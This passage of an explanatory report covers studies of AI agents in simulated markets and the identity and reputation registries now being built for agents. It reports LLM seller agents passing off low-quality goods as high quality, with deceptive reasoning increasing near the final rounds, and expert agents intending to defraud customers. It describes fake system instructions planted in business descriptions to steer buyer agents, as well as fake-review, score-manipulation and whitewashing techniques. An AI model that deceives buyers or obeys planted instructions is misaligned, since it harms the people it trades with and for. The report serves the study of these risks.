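| Sells low quality as high | 8 − 2 = 6 | 4 − 8 = −4 |

Lei and colleagues measured intent by interviewing every seller in every round. Each question described a weakness of the rating system and offered two answers, one that exploited it and one that did not. The interviews did not enter the sellers' memory, so they could not influence later decisions. The table shows how often sellers chose the exploiting answer for each weakness.

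| Weakness | Share |
|---|---|
| No future after the last round | 100% |
| A new identity wipes out bad reviews | 63% |
| New sellers have no record yet | 43% |
| A good rating can be built cheaply and used later | 23% |
| Ratings appear after a delay | 16% |

The 100% comes from a hypothetical question. In every round, the interviewer asked sellers to imagine that the market was about to close and their reputation would be deleted, then asked whether they would sell low quality to maximise profit. Other questions were also leading. In the question about identity, the interviewer told sellers that they had many bad reviews because of past fraud, whether or not this was true. In the question about cheap ratings, the interviewer asked if they would cut prices, which sellers couldn't do in this market and which even an honest newcomer might want to do.

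The sellers' actions were milder. In these runs, they passed off low quality as high in 26% of the units they listed. Their written reasoning about such listings turned to deception more often in the last three rounds, which fits the late betrayal in Sobel's model. People do something similar. Lei and colleagues cite a study of eBay in which sellers received 44% more negative feedback before they left.

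Even 26% is low given the market's payoffs. Buyers bought every unit on sale, whatever the seller's rating, so a bad rating never reduced a seller's sales. A seller that knew this and cared only about profit would have cheated on every unit from the first round. According to the prompt, however, a higher rating might attract more buyers, so the sellers may have held back to avoid losing sales.

Lei and colleagues also let sellers back each claim of high quality with a "warrant", a deposit of 8. A buyer could pay 1 to challenge the claim, and the seller lost the deposit if the claim was proven false. Cheating on a unit with a warrant then earns an average of 6 − 8p, where p is the chance of a challenge, so honesty is more profitable once p is above one quarter. The average number of misdescribed units sold per run fell from 46 to 14, while sellers' profits rose by about a third and buyers'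 gains nearly doubled. Unlike a rating, a deposit works just as well in the last round. But sellers could choose not to offer one, and these buyers would have bought from them anyway.

### Fake credentials and planted orders

A liar's success also depends on the buyer. In *Magentic Marketplace* (October 2025), Bansal, Hua and colleagues simulated AI agents looking for restaurants and building contractors on behalf of customers, and gave some businesses dishonest descriptions. The lies included fake awards and certificates, invented reviews, and false warnings of food poisoning at rival restaurants. Some descriptions also contained fake system instructions for the customer's agent to choose that business or avoid its competitors.

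| Customer's model | False claims | Planted instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Almost no effect | Almost no effect |
| GPT-4.1 | Little effect | Little effect |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Little effect | Some effect in the restaurant market |
| GPT-4o | More payments to the liar | Often all payments to the liar |
| GPT-OSS-20B | More payments to the liar | Often all payments to the liar |
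| Qwen3-4B | More payments to the liar | Often all payments to the liar |
| Qwen3-14B | Too few purchases to judge | Too few purchases to judge |

GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3-4B were especially easy to sway with fake credentials and reviews. The stronger models' resistance is encouraging, but every credential in the test was false, so an agent that ignored all credentials would have done equally well. An honest business would gain nothing from showing such an agent a real certificate.

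All the models, including those that resisted false claims, strongly favoured the first offer they received, choosing it between 60% and 100% of the time. Sonnet 4.5 chose it every time in some tests. A deceiver that answers quickly could therefore win the order before an honest rival has sent its evidence.

Huang, Payne and colleagues (2026) report in *Whimsical Strategies Break AI Agents* that sellers running GPT-5.1, a newer model, sometimes accepted a loss when buyers made outlandish false claims, such as that an international treaty capped the price of coffee beans.

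### What each platform can see

The four markets give the platform or the buyer very different evidence, which largely determines how a lie can be punished.

| Study | Evidence about the seller | Cost of a lie |
|---|---|---|
| Mittal | Advertised skills, and tests with known answers | Less work in future |
| Yang and colleagues | Complaints, some of them mistaken | A lower rating and fewer sales |
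| Lei and colleagues, ratings only | Buyers' ratings after delivery | A lower rating, but no lost sales |
| Lei and colleagues, with deposits | True quality, when a buyer pays for a challenge | The deposit |
| Bansal and colleagues | Descriptions and messages | None |

Bansal and colleagues' market has no ratings or history, so it tests only whether buyers believe what they read. The deposits in Lei and colleagues' market rely on the strongest evidence, because the simulation has access to each product's true quality and settles every challenge correctly. Yang and colleagues' platform has weaker evidence, which is closer to what a real platform would have.

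### How far to trust the simulated buyers

Akerlof's market collapses because buyers expect to be cheated and lower their offers, but the simulated buyers rarely do this. Lei and colleagues calculate that sensible buyers in their ratings-only market would refuse every product advertised as high quality, leaving only honest sales of low-quality products, whereas GPT-4o bought everything.

*LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries* (Erlei and Meub, 2026) found a similar lack of suspicion in markets for expert services, such as repairs, where customers can't tell even afterwards what they needed. Customers' agents entered the market when prices were low enough, without considering how much the expert stood to gain by cheating them. Expert agents that weren't told to care about others intended to defraud customers, and continued to do so in repeated dealings because customers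 didn't punish them. Compared with people in an earlier laboratory experiment, the agents took part much more often, and their trade was concentrated among fewer sellers.

These markets may therefore overstate how much a dishonest seller can earn from wary customers, and understate how much trade would be lost to distrust. They are a better guide to what happens when firms delegate purchasing to similar agents. Agents in *CoopEval* also gave partners little reward for a good record.

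### How far to trust the complaints

In Yang and colleagues' market, a formula generates the complaints. Each misled buyer complains with some probability, and each satisfied buyer complains by mistake with a lower probability. But buyers can't check many of the features that sellers invent, such as "organic", even after using the product. A buyer who never discovers the lie has no reason to complain, so a seller could safely fabricate these features and stay honest about the ones that buyers can test.

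The formula also doesn't account for malicious complaints. Suppose the honest seller in the earlier example has 100 buyers, five of whom complain by mistake, and a rival arranges ten more complaints. The complaint rate rises to 0.15, and the penalty is (1 + 3.6 × 0.9) × 0.075, about 0.32, or 1.6 stars. The factor meant to catch trusted liars makes this attack most damaging to the sellers with the best ratings. A platform could accept complaints only from confirmed buyers, but the rival could still place ten small orders and complain about each one.

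Delay is also a problem for the manufacturer. A weak component may take a year to fail inside a finished product, and the supplier's agent may have closed its account by then.

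## Identity and reputation registries now being built for agents

A supplier's agent can close its account and return under a new name, leaving its old ratings behind. A record of past conduct is useful to a buyer only if the buyer can tell that the record belongs to the agent it is dealing with. By late 2026, several groups were building public registries for this purpose. The Agent Name Service (ANS) ties an agent to an internet domain name. ERC-8004 gives an agent an entry on a blockchain, a public ledger that many computers maintain together.

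### Registering under a domain name

*Agent Name Service v2 (ANS)* (Courtney, Narajala and colleagues, 2026), a draft from April, sets out the procedure. Suppose the supplier's agent is at sales.supplier.example.

1. The supplier sends a registration authority its domain name, a version number, an address where other agents can reach the agent, and a request for a certificate. It creates its own private key and never shares it.
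2. The authority checks that the supplier controls the domain, for instance by asking it to put a code in the domain's public records. Website owners pass the same test to get certificates for secure connections.
3. The supplier gets two certificates. One covers the domain, and the other covers a name that includes the version, ans://v1.0.0.sales.supplier.example.
4. The authority adds the registration to a public log, from which nobody can delete an entry unnoticed.
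5. The supplier adds records to its domain that direct other agents to its address and its log entry.

The manufacturer's agent looks up these records, connects, and makes the supplier's agent prove that it holds the private key. If the manufacturer's agent checks only the ordinary website certificate, the draft calls this Bronze. For Silver, it also compares the certificate with a fingerprint in the domain's records, and for Gold it checks the log as well. The tiers describe how much the manufacturer's agent checked, not the quality of the supplier's agent.

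Checking that an entry is in the log takes little data. The log's operator hashes every entry, then hashes the results in pairs, level by level, until one hash is left, which it signs. To prove an entry is included, the operator supplies one neighbouring hash from each level. A log of a billion entries has about 30 levels, so the proof is under a kilobyte.

The manufacturer's agent also needs to know what the supplier's agent can do. Under the Agent2Agent protocol (A2A), the owner can sign the card that lists the agent's skills, which lets readers detect any later change. The signature also shows who published the card, but the skills on it are the owner's claims. ANS adds an optional signed "Trust Card" with references to outside evidence such as security audits. In the draft's sample card, an auditor issued one of the two claims and the agent's owner issued the other.

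The Linux Foundation, a non-profit organisation that hosts open-source projects, took on the Agent Name Service (ANS) on 10 November 2026. The project's website, *Verifiable identity for AI agents*, still describes the specification's seven documents as drafts. Working code exists, and the Linux Foundation reports early uses in tools for finding agents. One directory can verify ANS identities, and a search tool has passed the tests for a related standard. Neither shows how well ANS works between firms that distrust each other.

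### A deceiver that registers properly

A fraudulent supplier can own its domain, keep its private key safe, sign its card and pass every check at the Gold level, and its agent can still say that a defective batch meets the specification. An honest supplier would pass the same checks, so the manufacturer can't use them to judge whether the agent is honest.

The manufacturer does at least know which domain to hold responsible. Flanagan (2026), in *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?*, considers liability perhaps the best reason to identify agents. But a domain can belong to a shell company with no assets. Courtney and colleagues describe an impostor that registers a domain resembling a real supplier's and asks for $50,000. The impostor could also register that domain with ANS, so the payer still has to know the supplier's correct domain. A company identifier would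 help, but it is optional in the April draft. Le Fil IA's *Le standard ANS fait du nom de domaine l'identité des agents IA* (2026), an automated news summary, reports that the project has postponed the identifier and that a partner checking offline may take up to 2 hours and 10 minutes to learn that a registration has been revoked.

The version number has a similar limit. Owners are supposed to register a new version whenever they change the agent's software, but the authority doesn't inspect the running code. The log proves only which version the owner declared and when, so a supplier can replace its model without registering the change and keep a valid certificate. Hardware attestation could reveal the change, but Courtney and colleagues leave it to future work.

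Sine (2026) wrote in *Fortune*, in *AI agents still have a trust problem. The solution is waiting*, that ANS lets businesses verify whether an agent's software matches its registered version, and that it would help confirm what agents are authorised to do. But the checks in the April draft cover published descriptions and domain records, not running software, and according to the project's website, individual applications determine what an agent may do. Sine is an executive at GoDaddy, which sells domain names and contributed to the standard. DigiCert, which sells certificates, is another of ANS's eleven supporters, according to 商傳媒's *Linux 基金會推 AI 代理身分標準 攜手 11 家科技巨頭防偽冒* (2026). Both companies stand to gain if every agent needs a domain and certificates.

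Identification can also threaten honest users' privacy. Flanagan gives the example of someone whose agent looks for a flight that suits a medical condition and gets them to a job interview without their employer finding out. If several services can link that agent's requests, they can piece together what its user wants to keep private. In China, where the national internet registry CNNIC issues agent identifiers, *Accountable yet Anonymous AI Agents* (2026) describes a system that divides knowledge of who is behind an agent, so that agents can be both accountable and anonymous.

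### ERC-8004 and its three registries

ANS records who registered an agent but not how it behaved. ERC-8004 tries to cover both, without a central authority. De Rossi, Crapis and Ellis (2025), in *ERC-8004*, proposed it in August 2025, and it went live on the Ethereum blockchain on 29 January 2026. It has three parts:

- The Identity Registry gives each agent a numbered token that points to a file with its description and addresses.
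- The Reputation Registry stores scores from other parties.
- The Validation Registry is meant to hold the results of independent checks, in which a validator might repeat the agent's work or examine an attestation or a zero-knowledge proof.

A supplier's agent registers by paying a small transaction fee. The manufacturer's agent looks up the supplier's agent by number, reads its file and scores, and decides whether to deal with it. One version of Ethereum's *ERC 8004* standard states that registration can't guarantee that an agent's advertised skills work or that the agent is harmless. Reputation and validation are supposed to provide evidence of both.

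The Validation Registry would provide the strongest evidence, but *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (Xiong, Li and colleagues, 2026) found no confirmed deployment of it on the three main blockchains that host ERC-8004. The paper's data include every registration and review up to 13 May 2026.

| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registered agents | 32,343 | 90,145 | 50,985 |
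| Agents with a valid file and a declared service | 3% | 4% | 15% |
| Reviews | 3,058 | 29,444 | 122,798 |
| Reviews with no evidence of a dealing | 98.7% | 100.0% | 99.3% |
| Reviewers flagged as probable fakes | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
| Rated agents with no reviews left once flagged ones are removed | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |

Only about 12,000 of the 173,000 registrations, or 7%, had a valid file that named any service. Over half of the registrations on Ethereum didn't point to a file. The number of registrations is therefore a poor measure of how many agents are active.

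### Fake reviews

One person can pose as many reviewers, which computer scientists call a Sybil attack. ERC-8004 forbids an agent's owner from reviewing it, but the owner can do so from a new blockchain account. To find fakes, Xiong and colleagues traced where each reviewer's first funds came from and flagged groups that shared a source. A shared source doesn't prove that one person controls the whole group, since a platform might fund accounts for many separate users. But on Base, only 6.2% of reviewers had ever sent the kind of payment agents there usually accept, so most had probably never bought anything from the agents they rated.

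Moving a score is easy because the registry's built-in summary is a plain average and the contract barely limits the numbers that reviewers can enter. If an agent has n reviews with an average of m, a single review of

(n + 1)τ − nm

moves the average to any target τ. An agent with ten reviews averaging 60 needs one review of 11 × 90 − 10 × 60 = 390 to reach 90. The most-reviewed agent had 1,552 reviews averaging 99.9, and one review of about −155,000 would reduce its average to zero.

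If the registry capped review scores at 100, the agent with ten reviews would need 30 perfect ones to reach 90. At Base's median fee of $0.0027 a review, that would cost about 8 cents. The typical agent needs only one review. There is little to steal so far. The median agent on Base whose payments Xiong and colleagues could trace had received 70 cents, though that is still 259 times the cost of one review. They did not establish whether anyone had lost money because of manipulated scores.

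Among agents that also had other reviews, the flagged reviews raised scores on Ethereum by an average of 11 points but lowered them on the other two blockchains. Some groups worked through long lists of agents, posting the same few scores and labels, which looks more like automated mass posting than sellers praising themselves.

The designers expected buyers to count only reviewers they trust, and the registry lets buyers filter reviews this way. But Xiong and colleagues found that the services meant to identify trustworthy reviewers did not yet exist. The version of the standard on Ethereum's website has another safeguard, which lets only clients authorised by the agent review it. A deceiver can authorise its own fake clients, though, and the contracts now in use accept reviews without authorisation.

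Xiong and colleagues recommend using the median instead of the average, limiting the influence of accounts funded from the same source, and requiring each review to cite a real payment or task. The last rule would make fake reviews more expensive, but a supplier could still pay itself from a second account and lose only the fees.

*AgentValve* (2026) proposes a way to limit the trust that fake identities can gain without having to detect them. Agents extend a limited amount of trust to each other, and trust reaches strangers only through these links. Suppose honest agents extend a total of 100 units of trust to members of a group. The group can create a thousand more identities that vouch for each other, but honest agents still extend only 100 units to it. This limits the damage from a deceiver with many names, but does less against one that has earned a lot of real trust under a single name.

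### Dropping a bad name

A deceiver with a bad record can improve it with fake reviews or escape it by whitewashing, which means dropping its name and starting again under a new one.

ANS makes this harder within one domain. When the supplier registers version 1.1.0, the log links it to version 1.0.0, so a service that scores agents can keep one record for the domain. If control of the domain passes to someone else, the authority has to revoke the old registration. This should stop a new owner from quietly taking over a good name, if the authority notices the change. It may not notice when a fraudster buys the whole company, because the domain's registered owner may stay the same.

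But the supplier can buy another domain for a few dollars and register there with an empty record. A company identifier would let a scoring service link the two domains, which is one reason its postponement matters. ANS also leaves scoring to other services, which will have to deal with fake reviews.

Whitewashing is even easier with ERC-8004, where a new identity costs only a transaction fee. On Ethereum, one transaction registered 182 agents. A deceiver can also move to another blockchain. Agents can list the identities they hold on other blockchains, but nobody verifies the list. Xiong and colleagues found no significant correlation between the scores that the same agents had on different blockchains.

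Someone can also buy a good reputation, because an ERC-8004 identity is a token that its owner can sell. The new owner may run different software under the same identity. A developer in the *ERC-8004* discussion on the Ethereum Magicians forum raised a similar objection, that an agent may not give the same results after a sale.

Buyers can discourage whitewashing by treating newcomers worse. Suppose they pay a new agent 3 less per order for its first ten orders. Changing its name then costs a deceiver 30, which deters a lie worth 20 but not one worth 40. Every honest newcomer also loses 30. A refundable deposit would be fairer to them because they would get most of their money back.

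### Research that aims at the claims themselves

Even if a registry had no fake reviews or discarded names, the manufacturer could not use it to check whether this batch meets the specification. Scaling Trust, the British research programme run by ARIA, is more ambitious. Its goal is for agents to turn their users' wishes into a precise security policy, negotiate a shared policy with other agents, choose or design a protocol that enforces it, and report back in a way that users can check. In one of its examples, a borrower shares a financial history with a lender and receives proof that the lender has deleted it.

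ARIA's programme is still a plan. The February 2026 version proposes funding open-source tools and basic research, and running an "Arena" where teams will test agents against each other for multi-million-pound prizes. Its measures of success include whether the tools withstand attack in competitions and whether some companies adopt them. ARIA considers secure hardware practical already, but considers cryptography, which offers stronger guarantees, still impractical for many uses. It also lists basic unsettled questions, such as whether two agents can safely negotiate in ordinary language.

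The Centre for Cryptographic Trust Infrastructure (CCTI), which ARIA funds through this programme, works on the supplier's problem. Its *Trust infrastructure for AI agents* describes two layers. The first would tie data to its source, such as a particular meter, and the second would combine that data into proofs that keep the supplier's records confidential.

CCTI hypothesizes that agents with such proofs will reach agreements that people, or agents without cryptography, would not, but it has not yet reported any results. To test this, researchers could have the same agents negotiate with and without proofs, include some suppliers that lie, and count the good deals made and the bad ones avoided. The outcome is uncertain because the hard bargainers in Sarker and colleagues' experiment blocked acceptable deals even after correctly identifying the saboteur. The first layer also needs a physical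 test, because a meter attached to the wrong chimney can still produce correctly signed readings.
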